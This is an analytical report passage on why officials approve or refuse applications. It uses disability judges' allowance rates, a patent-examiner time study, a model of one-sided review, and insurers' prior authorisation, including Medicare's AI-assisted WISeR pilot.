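Chance can't account for much of a gap this large. Even if each judge had decided only 160 cases, the fewest for any judge the inspector general singled out, the gap would be 70 points, give or take about 8. Chance probably does affect which judges look most extreme. The inspector general examined the 12 judges with the highest rates and the 12 with the lowest, and 20 of those 24 had decided fewer cases than their office colleagues averaged, as one would expect if small caseloads produce more extreme rates. But with caseloads of this size, chance moves a rate by only a few points.

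The imperfect rotation of cases among judges matters more. Terminally ill claimants and some disabled veterans can skip the queue, cases sent back on appeal generally return to the same judge, and some judges decide cases for several offices. Suppose a fifth of each judge's cases came from outside the shared rotation, and the lenient judge approved every such case while the strict judge refused every one. They would still have approved about 89 and 26 percent of their remaining cases, a gap of more than 62 points.

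Allowance rates also leave out claims that were dismissed, for example because the claimant failed to appear or withdrew. One judge on the high list decided 160 claims and dismissed another 113. That judge's allowance rate was 88 percent, but only about half of the 273 claimants won benefits.

### Whether a gap means error

The inspector general's staff interviewed 27 people at nine hearing offices about why the rates differ. Twelve said that judges interpret the same evidence differently. Nine cited access to health care and the amount of medical evidence, and seven cited local demographics. Health care and demographics could explain why one city's judges allow more claims than another's, but not why two judges in the same office differ by 70 points.

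*Social Security Awards Depend More on Judge than Facts* (2011), by TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, compared judges only with colleagues in the same office and also found that outcomes depended on the judge. In the median office, the award rates of the most and least generous judges were 42 percentage points apart. In the Dallas North office, one judge granted 7 percent of claims and another 91 percent. The Social Security Administration sharply criticised the study.

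This measure exaggerates disagreement in large offices, since the gap between the highest and lowest rates tends to grow with the number of judges. Dallas North had 15 judges, while the office with the smallest gap had four. But when TRAC looked at only the middle half of each office's judges, the typical gap was still 18 points, so a few unusual judges can't explain all the disagreement. Still, the study's title is too strong, because a gap in grant rates shows that the judge matters but not how much the facts matter.

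The SSA Office of the Inspector General concludes that a very high or low allowance rate does not in itself indicate wrong decisions. Its main evidence is the agree rate, the share of a judge's reviewed decisions that SSA's Appeals Council found acceptable. Most of the 24 judges with extreme allowance rates had agree rates above 70 percent.

The Council accepts a judge's decision if substantial evidence supports it and it contains no legal error or abuse of discretion serious enough to justify reversing it or sending it back. Substantial evidence means, roughly, enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if another reasonable person would reject it. The reviewer therefore checks whether the judge's decision is defensible rather than deciding the claim again.

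Two opposite judges can both pass. For example, suppose that of every 100 claims, 21 are so strong that no reasonable judge could refuse them, 9 are so weak that no reasonable judge could allow them, and the other 70 are arguable.

| | Strong claims (21) | Arguable claims (70) | Weak claims (9) | Allowance rate | Agree rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lenient judge** | Allows | Allows | Refuses | 91% | 100% |
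| **Strict judge** | Allows | Refuses | Refuses | 21% | 100% |

The Council would uphold every decision by both judges, even though they disagree on 70 of 100 claims. A high agree rate therefore can't show whether either judge has the right threshold.

The actual agree rates are lower than those in the example. An agree rate of just over 70 percent means the Council found fault with nearly three in ten of the decisions it reviewed. For comparison, GAO reports that the Council sent back 13 percent of the decisions it reviewed in fiscal year 2016. The Council had also reviewed only 2 to 159 decisions for each of the 24 judges.

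Another SSA unit had looked more closely at 12 of these judges, seven among the most lenient and five among the strictest, reading 35 to 61 decisions by each. It identified problems such as findings that lacked substantial evidence and medical records that the judge hadn't fully evaluated. The inspector general gives no error rate from these reviews and did not check whether the unit's conclusions were right.

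The disagreement is partly about whether an arguable claim has a right answer. SSA officials told GAO that the variation was unsurprising, because judges are independent and hear complex appeals. If the law permits either answer, neither judge is wrong and the disagreement bound doesn't measure errors. But a claimant with an arguable case would still win or lose depending on which judge the rotation assigned, which is hard to defend in a programme that is supposed to apply one standard. The inspector general is right that an extreme rate doesn't prove error, but the agree rates give little reason to think the extreme judges are accurate.

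In the example of the two judges, a single AI examiner could allow 21 percent of claims or 91 percent, depending on its threshold, and pass review either way. The office would have to choose the threshold deliberately, because checking whether the reasoning is defensible wouldn't determine where to set it.

### What has narrowed since 2010

The number of judges with approval rates above 70 percent fell by two-thirds between fiscal years 2010 and 2023, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General. None of the 24 extreme judges in 2023 had been among the extreme judges in the office's two earlier reports.

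Much of this change reflects lower allowance rates overall. The average rate fell from a peak of 70 percent in 2008 to 57 percent in 2023. If rates followed a bell curve with the 55-point spread that GAO found, that drop would reduce the share of judges above 70 percent from 50 to about 22 percent, even if judges still differed as much as before.

The evidence that judges' decisions have become more alike is weak. GAO estimated that the gap for a typical claim shrank from 50 percentage points in 2007 to 45 in 2015. SSA officials credited closer review and better training (see the section on audits). But GAO couldn't determine whether the decline was statistically significant, and the gap in the raw rates stayed at about 55 points. GAO's adjusted estimates stop in 2015, and the inspector general's newer figures aren't adjusted for differences between claims.

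The gap between the highest and lowest judges' allowance rates nationwide barely changed, from 91 percentage points in 2010 to 89 in 2023. San Antonio had the second-largest gap in TRAC's ranking, and in 2023 two of its judges allowed 18 and 19 percent of claims while the office averaged 51 percent. Covington, Georgia, had one of the smallest gaps in that ranking, at 18 points, but by 2023 one of its judges allowed 89 percent of claims while the office averaged 57 percent.

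## What less time per case does to approvals

Experienced patent examiners may grant more applications than newcomers because they have less time to find reasons for refusing. The Patent Office sets the expected hours for each application based on the invention's technology and the examiner's federal pay grade, which for most examiners runs from GS-7 to GS-14. Each promotion cuts the hours, so a GS-14 examiner gets about half as much time as a GS-7 examiner would for the same application.

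Frakes and Wasserman used these promotions in their 2014 study to see what happens when the same examiner gets less time. They matched 1.4 million applications, filed from March 2001 onwards and given a final decision by July 2012, with personnel records for about 9,000 examiners.

### Promotions that cut an examiner's hours

Their statistical model splits the chance of a grant into parts:

chance of a grant = examiner effect + year effect + grade effect + experience effect

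The examiner effect accounts for any lasting leniency or strictness, so it doesn't matter if lenient examiners are promoted more often or stay longer. The grade effect is how much more often, in percentage points, the same examiner grants at each grade than at GS-7. The table shows it next to the hours for one of the most complex fields (artificial intelligence) and one of the simplest (compound tools).

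| Grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | Same, adjusted for experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

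When examiners' hours per case fall by half, the grant rate rises by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the method. The 19-point estimate leaves out the effect of experience. The 9-point estimate comes from only the examiners who were promoted from GS-7 to GS-14 during the study.

Frakes and Wasserman grouped examiners' experience into two-year blocks to separate its effect from that of the calendar year. At a given grade, examiners' grant rates rose by almost 8 percentage points after the first two years, stayed level until about the fifth, and had fallen back to their starting level by the fourteenth. When Frakes and Wasserman compared different examiners instead of following the same ones over time, they found the steady rise with experience that Lemley and Sampat had reported. That rise seems to come more from promotion and differences between examiners than from added years of experience.

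The timing of the changes is the most persuasive part of the study. When examiners reached GS-14, their grant rates jumped to 11 points above their early GS-12 level. The rates then drifted down, and from the ninth year at GS-14 they were about 7 points below where they had been on arrival at that grade. If examiners simply grew lax or cynical with age, the rates should have kept rising between promotions. Frakes and Wasserman think examiners gradually learn to build rejections in the time they have, until the next promotion cuts it again. Higher pay is an unlikely explanation, because examiners can also get raises within a grade, and their grant rates fell over those years.

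The examiners' other work changed as you would expect if they were short of time. Obviousness rejections, which take the longest to write, average 45 percent of all grounds for rejection, and that share fell by 4.4 percentage points. Rejections for lack of usefulness or for claiming something nobody may patent, which need no search, didn't fall. In granted patents, the share of cited prior art that the examiner had found, rather than the applicant, fell by 4 points from an average of 55 percent. This share is a crude measure of how much examiners search, partly because it leaves out refused applications.

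### Whether time or supervision explains the rise

Promotion can also free an examiner from supervision. Up to the first stage of GS-13, a senior colleague must review an examiner's decisions. After the next promotion, the examiner can sign first office actions alone, and at GS-14 the examiner can sign everything. Examiners may then grant more because nobody is checking whether they searched properly.

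Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which cut the hours without changing who signs. The table supports them, but less firmly after adjusting for experience. Without that adjustment, the two promotions that brought signing authority raised the grant rate by 2.6 and 2.9 points, much like the others. With it, they raised the rate by 2.7 and 3.1 points, while none of the four earlier promotions added more than 1.8. Yet these two promotions cut the hours least, by about 8 percent each compared with 10 to 13 percent for the others, so they should have had the smallest effects if time were all that mattered.

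Signing authority therefore probably accounts for some of the rise in approvals at the top. The rise up to the first stage of GS-13 is safer evidence on the effect of time. Over that range, the approval rate rose by 5 points on the adjusted estimate and 13.5 on the unadjusted one, while hours per case fell by 39 percent.

Supervisors might also relax informally, long before the rules allow it. Frakes and Wasserman respond that obviousness rejections fell most, but an examiner who was shirking would presumably also drop the most laborious task first. Their better answer is that grant rates jump at promotion and then decline. To produce that pattern, supervisors would have to relax suddenly at each promotion and then slowly tighten up again, which is hard to believe.

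The estimates for the lowest grades are less reliable. Frakes and Wasserman tested whether promotion changed the share of applications from large organisations, which an examiner can't influence. That share rose by almost 4 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-11, then barely moved. The newest examiners may therefore have received somewhat different applications, perhaps weaker ones. Most examiners also leave the lowest grades within a year, so researchers have little chance to observe them gaining experience without a promotion.

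### What the extra patents were worth

A higher grant rate isn't necessarily worse. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time mostly decide correctly, which would make most of the extra grants false accepts. But examiners with plenty of time might also write clever rejections of good inventions. To test their assumption, they looked at what happened to the patents afterwards.

US patent owners must pay renewal fees to keep a patent in force, and they tend to abandon patents that aren't worth the fee. On average, owners renewed 89 percent of patents at four years and 72 percent at eight. Patents that an examiner granted at GS-14 had renewal rates 22 percentage points lower at four years and 42 points lower at eight than patents the same examiner had granted at GS-7.

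The extra patents alone can't explain these falls. If promotion to GS-14 raises an examiner's grant rate by 19 points, to at least the office average of 68 percent, the extra patents are at most 28 percent of the examiner's grants. Even if owners abandoned every one of them, the renewal rate would fall by no more than 28 points. The eight-year fall is one and a half times that. The extra patents could explain the four-year fall only if owners abandoned more than three-quarters of them. The renewal estimates may also reflect other changes over an examiner's career because, unlike the adjusted grant rates, they don't separate promotion from experience.

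The difference in later citations was smaller. Patents granted by examiners at GS-14 drew about 6 percent fewer citations per claim than those granted at GS-11, and the citations came from a narrower range of technologies. But citations rose between GS-7 and GS-11, which fits the suspicion that new examiners receive weaker applications.

This evidence suggests that the extra patents were less valuable than the rest. It doesn't show that they were invalid, since an owner may drop a valid patent because the product failed. Combined with the fall in searching and in obviousness rejections, the evidence makes false accepts the most likely explanation for many of the extra grants, but the study can't show how many were false accepts.

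Using the unadjusted estimates, Frakes and Wasserman calculate that if every examiner had GS-7 hours, the office's grant rate would fall by about 14 points, which means 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year. Every adjusted effect in the table is less than three-fifths of the unadjusted one, so the adjusted fall would be about 8 points at most. That is still a large effect for a staffing rule, although whether the extra hours would justify their cost is a separate question.

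### The disability judges' quota

In October 2007, the Social Security Administration's chief administrative law judge set every judge a goal of "500–700 legally sufficient decisions each year". At the time, 56 percent of the judges decided fewer than 500. A judge who works about 2,000 hours a year has four hours for each case at 500 decisions, and less than three at 700.

The judges' union and three of its members sued. They said that the agency disciplined judges who missed the goal, which made it a quota, and that the quota pushed judges to approve claims. A judge has to write a refusal carefully because the claimant can appeal it to the federal courts, but nobody appeals an award, so a judge in a hurry saves time by approving. The union argued that this pressure interfered with the independence that federal law guarantees to judges in such hearings.

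The union lost in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin*. Posner (2015) wrote for the federal appeals court in Chicago that a higher quota changes working conditions. Civil service law governs such changes, and it gave the judges no remedy. He said the union's argument would have had merit if the agency had set the quota to get more awards, but the union didn't claim that, and the agency was under pressure to spend less. He compared the judges to workers on a poultry line who leave more bone in the meat when the belt speeds up, and whose work gets worse without anyone saying they have lost their independence.

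Posner thought, however, that if the agency cut hearings to 15 minutes for efficiency, the harm might be serious enough to raise a constitutional question. Judge Kenneth Ripple agreed with the result but warned that even well-meant management can seriously damage the work of judging. Because the court dismissed the case on legal grounds, it never had to decide whether the quota had raised approvals.

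Judges plausibly have more reason to award a claim than to refuse it, because only refusals face the courts. People with very different interests accept this, including the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group that favours tighter disability rules. *Inconsistency and Angst in District Court Resolution of Social Security Disability Appeals* (Krent and Morris, 2016) explains that the agency can't appeal an award but can review one on its own initiative before it becomes final. Still, a judge who refuses a claim has good reason to expect the decision to be scrutinised. Federal courts decide more than 10,000 disability appeals a year, all of them from refusals, and ACUS, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, found that the courts were sending 45 percent of cases back.

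### Do busy judges approve more?

Posner noted evidence that judges who decide the most cases also award benefits in a higher share of them. The union's argument predicts this pattern, but it would occur even if no judge ever changed a decision to save time.

Suppose an award takes three hours and a refusal takes five. A lenient judge who awards 80 percent of claims spends 3.4 hours on the average case and finishes about 590 a year. A strict one who awards 40 percent spends 4.2 hours and finishes about 480. The lenient judge finishes more cases because awards take less time, not because of the quota. But the example also shows the pressure the union described, because to reach 500 decisions without working longer, the strict judge would have to raise his awards from 40 to 50 percent.

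A regression study by Woehl found that administrative law judges made a larger share of disability awards where their workloads were heavier. This is weaker evidence of leniency than it seems, because when more claims reach the judges, more of the awards will come from them even if each judge is as strict as before.

The national trend offers little support for the union's claim that the quota drove approvals up. The average allowance rate peaked in 2008, just after the agency announced the goal, and then fell. The fall counts against the claim but doesn't refute it, because closer review of judges' decisions may have hidden an effect of the quota.

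A convincing test would copy the patent study and follow the same judges over time. Judges who decided fewer than 500 cases before October 2007 had to speed up, while those already above 500 did not. If the union was right, allowance rates should have risen in the first group relative to the second. Another test would compare regions. Krent and Morris found that federal judges in the Seventh, Ninth and Tenth Circuits sent disability cases back almost twice as often as those in the First and Fourth. Refusals in those three circuits should therefore take more care to write, so a quota should push the disability judges there harder towards approval.

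### The outcome that is cheapest to justify

Patent examiners and disability judges both have to do more work to refuse a case than to approve it. Time pressure should move decisions towards whichever outcome takes less work to justify, which in another office could be refusal.

The threshold rule from the start of the report can include this cost. There, *A* was the harm from a false accept, *R* the harm from a false reject and *p* the probability that the application qualifies. Suppose also that a refusal takes *t* more hours to justify than an approval, and that the official treats each hour as costing *h*. Refusing now costs *pR* + *ht*, while approving still costs (1 − *p*)*A*, so the official approves when:

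*p* > (*A* − *ht*) / (*A* + *R*)

Time pressure raises *h*, because every hour spent on one file delays the next. If either error does 10 units of harm, a refusal takes four hours longer than an approval, and each hour spent does half a unit of harm, the approval threshold is 40 percent. It falls to 30 percent if pressure doubles the harm per hour. If approval takes four hours longer instead, *t* is negative, and the same doubling raises the threshold from 60 to 70 percent.

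Officials with less time per case also gather less evidence, which makes them more likely to reach the default outcome: a grant at the Patent Office, but a refusal at a state disability agency. This can happen even if they don't care about saving time.

There is much less evidence that haste causes refusals. Posner gives a possible example from the federal courts, where caseloads rose steeply in the 1960s and 1970s and the number of judges didn't keep up. He guesses, without giving figures, that some judges may have responded by dismissing more cases early. A dismissal ends a lawsuit without a trial, so turning the plaintiff away was the quickest way to clear the docket.

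State disability offices would be a good place to look for the same effect. If busy state examiners wrongly refused more claims, more deserving claimants would end up before the judges, and the judges would account for a larger share of awards. Woehl found that the judges accounted for a smaller share where the initial workload was heavier. But a heavier initial workload also means more claims for the state examiners to award, so this finding doesn't rule out the effect.

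Pressure can also make refusals worse without making them more common. A study of disability litigation, quoted in the blog post *Interesting study on federal court* (2016), concluded that only a dramatic cut in judges' caseloads could improve decisions enough to sharply reduce the rate at which courts send cases back. Since only refusals reach the courts, this conclusion seems to imply that overloaded judges were writing poor refusals as well as easy approvals. A quota could therefore increase both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, as it would if it made judges less skilled as well as more lenient.

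An office can change which decision is quickest to make by changing which decisions it reviews. In 1980 Congress, worried that judges were overturning too many refusals by state agencies, told the government to resume reviewing judges' decisions on its own initiative. A follow-up study, described in *Ass'n of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984), found that the Appeals Council would have changed awards more often when they came from judges with above-average allowance rates. If a judge expects someone to read an award as critically as a refusal, the judge no longer saves much time by approving.

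### Higher output at the Patent Office

The Patent Office is now running something like the promotion experiment on its whole staff. According to GAO's November 2026 audit, it is requiring examiners to review more applications so that it can cut its backlog to under 599,000, a level last seen in 2020. The office set no deadline, and GAO thinks it is unlikely to reach the goal before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave.

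If the new requirements cut the time per application by 10 percent, Frakes and Wasserman's estimates imply that the grant rate would rise by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points, adding roughly 4,000 to 17,000 patents a year. The lower figures use the adjusted estimates for promotions that didn't bring signing authority. Both ranges assume that examiners would respond to a general speed-up as they did to promotion. That isn't certain, because a general speed-up also affects examiners who were already struggling, whereas promoted examiners have shown that they can work fast.

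Examiners were short of time before the change. In GAO's 2025 focus groups, nearly 50 examiners said they put output ahead of quality and applications had become more complex. GAO had already recommended in 2007 that the office re-examine the assumptions behind its production goals. According to Frakes and Wasserman, the hours allotted for each technology had barely changed since 1976, apart from two hours that the office added to every application in 2010. A consultant's report from that year quotes a junior examiner who felt that instead of doing what was right, "I'm essentially fighting for my life."

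The share of examiners leaving each year rose from 2.9 percent in fiscal year 2020 to 7.6 percent in 2025, and was still 7.6 percent in August 2026. For a workforce of 8,944, which GAO counted at the end of fiscal year 2024, that increase means about 680 departures a year instead of 260. The examiners' union and former officials told GAO that the push for output could keep departures high.

The effect of these departures on approvals is not obvious. New examiners usually start at low grades, where they get more hours per application and grant fewer of them, and Frakes and Wasserman note that their results challenge the common belief that retaining examiners is vital to patent quality. But a new GS-7 examiner gets through only about half as many applications as the GS-14 veteran she replaces, so the backlog is harder to clear and the other examiners face more pressure. The office has also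 cut training. If grant rates fall between promotions because examiners are learning to write better rejections, less training could slow that learning and lead them to grant more weak applications.

The office's wider use of AI search tools should have the opposite effect, because an examiner who finds the decisive document quickly needs less time to reject an application. Suppose an examiner has 20 hours per case and spends nine of them searching, and a tool halves the search time, saving her four and a half hours. If the office raises its production requirement so that she has only 17 hours, she still has more time to write rejections than before. If it allows only 14, she has less, and the office has used the tool to make grants faster rather than better.

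An AI examiner that drafts whole decisions would again change how much work approvals and rejections take. Its equivalent of an examiner's hours would be the amount of computation the office allows for each case. Rejections would be quick to draft, so the extra work they require, which now favours applicants, would almost disappear. But if a human official still has to sign decisions under a quota, the quickest option is to accept the draft, whether it approves or rejects. Time pressure would then push decisions towards the model's recommendation, and the time officials spend checking drafts would matter more than the time they once spent writing them.

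The Patent Office could use promotions to test whether the tools are helping, wherever senior examiners still get fewer hours per case. It could measure how much grant rates jump at each promotion, before and after examiners in a given field start using a new tool. If the tool reduces the time needed to reject an application, a cut in hours should matter less, and the jumps should shrink.

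## Why wrong approvals and wrong refusals come to light unequally

Even an official with plenty of time has a reason to approve doubtful applications. People who think they were wrongly refused can complain or appeal, but people who were wrongly approved keep the benefit and say nothing. This produces one-sided review, in which reviewers regularly check refusals but hardly ever check approvals. An official who wants to avoid being caught in a mistake is therefore safer approving.

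### Why officials give in

In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, Prendergast (2003) models how this affects an office with an applicant, an official and her superior. The applicant knows whether he qualifies. The official studies the case and reaches the right answer with probability *q*, which is higher if she makes an effort. The superior learns the truth only by paying for an investigation. If it reveals a mistake, he corrects the decision and penalises the official by the same amount for a wrong approval as for a wrong refusal.

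Applicants usually want the benefit whether they qualify or not, so they complain only about wrong refusals. The superior therefore can't find wrong approvals by investigating complaints.

Suppose the official believes that an applicant doesn't qualify. If she refuses him, she is wrong with probability 1 − *q*. He then complains, and the superior investigates a share *c* of complaints. If she approves him anyway, she is wrong with the higher probability *q*, but nobody complains, and the superior catches her only if he happens to check that approval, which he does for a share *m* of them. She will refuse only if:

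(1 − *q*) × *c* ≤ *q* × *m*

A superior who wants to correct errors with little effort will investigate complaints, because each one reliably indicates a mistake, and will check fewer approvals, because most are right. But this makes refusing riskier for the examiner than approving. To get honest refusals, the superior has to ignore some valid complaints and check more approvals.

The table below applies Prendergast's formulas to 1,000 cases, assuming that half the applicants qualify, officials are right 60 percent of the time, and the cost of investigating rises with the square of the share investigated. The first column shows the most efficient way to correct errors if officials were honest anyway. The second shows the cheapest way to keep them honest.

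| | If officials were always honest | To keep officials honest |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints investigated | 100% | 79% |
| Approvals checked | 40% | 53% |
| Total investigations | 400 | 421 |
| False accepts left uncorrected | 120 | 95 |
| False rejects left uncorrected | 0 | 42 |

The office investigates more and corrects fewer errors. Prendergast derives four distortions of this kind: the office ignores legitimate complaints, checks approvals more than it otherwise would, biases its oversight against applicants, and takes too long to decide. Delay helps because an official who has waited for more evidence has less to fear from refusing. In his model, officials would not be willing to refuse anyone without these distortions, so they need not be signs of bad management.

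He found some support for the model in the Los Angeles police, where arresting a suspect is like refusing an application and letting one go is like approving it. A guilty suspect who is let go won't complain. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* describes the study. Before 1998 the department investigated 50 to 70 percent of complaints against officers, and afterwards it investigated all of them. It fired 55 officers in 1998, up from an average of 13 a year. Narcotics arrests then fell by half between 1998 and 2001. The drop fits the model, particularly because drug crimes seldom have a victim who would complain when no arrest is made. But a scandal over the department's anti-gang officers had helped to prompt the new policy, and the scandal alone could have made officers more cautious. Officers may also have been right not to make some of the missing arrests.

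### The safest threshold for an official

A simpler version of the model shows how far fear of exposure can lower an official's threshold. Suppose a wrong refusal comes to light with probability *a* and a wrong approval with probability *s*, and the official suffers the same penalty for either. If an application has probability *p* of qualifying, her expected penalty is (1 − *p*)*s* for approving it and *pa* for refusing it. Approving is safer when:

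*p* > *s* / (*s* + *a*)

If half of wrong refusals come to light but only 2 percent of wrong approvals do, an official minimizes visible errors by approving any application with more than about a 4 percent chance of qualifying (0.02 / 0.52). Imagine 1,000 applications that each have a 10 percent chance of qualifying. Refusing them all would produce about 100 errors, of which 50 would come to light, while approving them all would produce about 900, of which only 18 would. The official therefore approves them all and looks more accurate. If the two errors were equally harmful, the best threshold would be 50 percent (the next section considers unequal harms).

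The office can raise the threshold by auditing more approvals:

| False accepts that come to light | Official's safest threshold |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 17% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% |

The first audits raise the threshold the most. If auditors caught every false accept they looked at, auditing about 15 percent of approvals would raise the threshold to 25 percent, but raising it to 50 percent would require auditing about half of approvals.

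Another remedy is to count each detected false accept *a*/*s* times, which is 25 times in this example. The expected penalty for approving becomes (1 − *p*)*a*, and the threshold rises to one half without any extra audits. This isn't one of Prendergast's remedies, because his model has a single penalty for both errors.

When the office uses the weighting to judge individuals, an official's penalty depends heavily on luck. An official who makes 50 false accepts in a year has a 36 percent chance that none will come to light and a 26 percent chance that two or more will, so her penalty could be zero or 50 units or more for the same quality of work. The office also has to know *s*. If the true figure were 4 percent rather than 2, a weight of 25 would raise the threshold to 67 percent, and officials would refuse applicants who probably qualified. Extra audits also give the office a chance to find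 and correct mistakes, which the weighting does not.

### Who contests a patent or a disability award

A company accused of infringing a patent has the money and the motive to challenge the patent's approval. This matters because Prendergast says his model is most relevant when those who lose from a wrong approval don't know about it or aren't organised enough to object.

But these challengers appear late, and only when a patent is worth fighting over. If, for illustration, a quarter of granted patents were invalid, the roughly one patent in 300 that the Patent Trial and Appeal Board invalidates would be at most 1.3 percent of the false accepts. Even with the patents that courts invalidate, an *s* of 2 percent is plausible.

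Applicants see every rejection and can respond straight away. Some wrong rejections still stay hidden, because an applicant may narrow the claims to satisfy a mistaken examiner instead of appealing. The patent then issues with no record of the error.

No one with money at stake contests a disability award. The Appeals Council can review awards, but it has to look for the wrong ones, while refused claimants bring their cases forward themselves. Because the Council has this power, Warshawsky and Marchand (2015) go too far in *Reforming Administrative Legal Review in Disability Insurance* when they argue that any error against an applicant can be fixed but an error against the taxpayer can't.

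Review is very different for state disability examiners, because reviewers check half of their awards before the awards take effect. If reviewers caught every mistake in the awards they checked, *s* would be about 50 percent and the pull towards approval would largely disappear. This difference in review could be one reason, besides new evidence and worsening health, why judges award so many claims that state examiners refused.

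Random checks suggest that judges' mistakes lean towards approval. Warshawsky and Marchand cite an inspector general's report on 1,022 randomly selected decisions from 2009 and 2010, in which reviewers were 40 percent more likely to disagree with an approval than with a refusal. Fear of appeals could produce this pattern, but so could a habit of writing refusals more carefully, since the reviewers look at the judge's reasoning.

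Judges may not have much to fear, however. They are exempt from performance ratings and bonuses, and the agency rarely manages to remove one. An exposed error may lead to little more than having to hear the case again. The size of the penalty cancels out of the *s*/(*s* + *a*) formula, so the threshold is 4 percent whether the official faces dismissal or a mild rebuke. This is the formula's main weakness as a description of people, because most officials also want to get the answer right, and that motive should count for more when they have less to fear.

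### When wrong refusals stay hidden

In health insurance, wrong refusals mostly stay hidden. Many insurers require prior authorisation, which means they cover a treatment only if the doctor gets their approval beforehand. The insurer pays for any treatment it wrongly approves, so it has good reason to look for false accepts. A false reject harms the patient, who may be too ill or too busy to fight it. If half of false accepts come to light but only a tenth of false rejects do, the formula gives a threshold of 83 percent.

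The fullest figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose over government-run Medicare. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7 percent. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.5 percent of the refusals, but 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least partly. Appeals therefore overturned about 380,000 refusals in full or in part, while about 3.6 million were never reviewed on appeal.

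No one knows how many of those 3.6 million were wrong. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would be about 2.9 million more false rejects. The true number is probably lower, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. A successful appeal also does not prove that the insurer made a mistake, since the doctor may have left a document out of the original request.

KFF, a health policy research group, has also collected newer figures from the largest insurers. They cover non-urgent requests in 2025, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2024 totals.

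| Type of plan | Requests refused | Appealed refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, for people on low incomes | 14% | 47% |
| Affordable Care Act marketplace, for people buying their own cover | 18% | 43% |

A high overturn rate can mean that the appeals work, so it doesn't show that Medicare Advantage plans make the worst refusals. If one of these plans rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, as KFF explains in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The other two types of plan have no automatic outside review. The health department's inspector general has suggested that the automatic review makes Medicare Advantage plans look harder at their own refusals on appeal.

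Exposing wrong refusals may not deter insurers if they lose no money when caught. Jeffrey Pfeffer, a management scholar at Stanford, told Butcher, who writes for the Academy of Management, that under the law governing employer health plans, an insurer that wrongly refuses a treatment owes only what it should have paid originally. Even if every wrongly refused patient appealed and won, the insurer would pay no more for the treatment than if it had approved it. If only 11.5 percent appealed and all of them won, the insurer would have to owe almost nine times the cost of the treatment before wrongful refusals stopped saving it money. This gives insurers a financial incentive to refuse, though it can't fully explain their decisions, since Medicare Advantage insurers approve more than 90 percent of requests.

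### Medicare's AI pilot

The government is now testing AI-assisted prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, which had rarely used prior authorisation before. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, began on 1 January 2026 in six states and covers more than a dozen services, including steroid injections for back pain. As GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) explains, private companies review the requests and receive a share of the spending they avert. By contrast, Medicare pays its ordinary claims contractors for the cost of their reviews.

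The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the pilot, included some protection against wrong refusals. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a clinician must review every refusal, and that a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. But the company loses that payment only if the patient appeals. Under traditional Medicare's older prior authorisation rules, patients appealed 6.4 percent of refusals in 2022 and won 28.7 percent of those appeals, according to KFF. At those rates, a company would lose its payment on fewer than 2 in every 100 refusals. CMS also cuts the pay of companies with low quality scores, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued for the pilot's records, found that the cut is only 5 to 10 percent.

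Some refusals may never reach an appeal. In the procedure that GAO describes, the appeal is against a refused claim, and doctors generally submit claims after treatment. If the patient gives up on the treatment when the company turns down the request, there is no claim to appeal.

A patient also can't contest a refusal without knowing about it. In February 2026 CMS told the company reviewing Arizona's requests that it had learned "no prior authorization determination letters had been sent" to patients or doctors. It told New Jersey's contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the limit for an initial decision was three. After doctors in Washington state complained, CMS questioned another company about blank or incomplete letters and its pattern of refusals. The Arizona company said its problems were technical and hadn't affected clinical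 review. Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that patients lost care they needed, but Cohen (2026) says in EFF's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the records include reports of patient harm.

University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* summarises the best evidence on the pilot's effects, a comparison of the six states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, use of the steroid injections fell by 15 percent and use of the other targeted services by about 20 percent. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, so the pilot probably caused the drop. For the injections, the fall shrank from 21 percent in the first quarter to 9 percent in the second, perhaps because doctors learned what the reviewers wanted. The researchers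 couldn't tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may not appear in the refusal figures, because a doctor put off by the paperwork may never request approval.

The AI's contribution is even harder to measure. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) cites a Washington Post analysis of requests in Texas, in which the companies approved 62 percent at first and 84 percent after human review. People may have overturned many bad AI refusals, or the software may have approved the easy cases and passed the rest to clinicians, as the rules intend. The 84 percent is below the 92 percent approved in Medicare Advantage, but WISeR deliberately covers services that CMS considers prone to waste. Under traditional Medicare's older rules, the approval rate was only about 77 percent in 2024. To measure the AI's errors, CMS would need to publish what the software recommended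 in each case, what the clinician decided, and how an independent reader judged both.

### What an AI examiner learns from appeals

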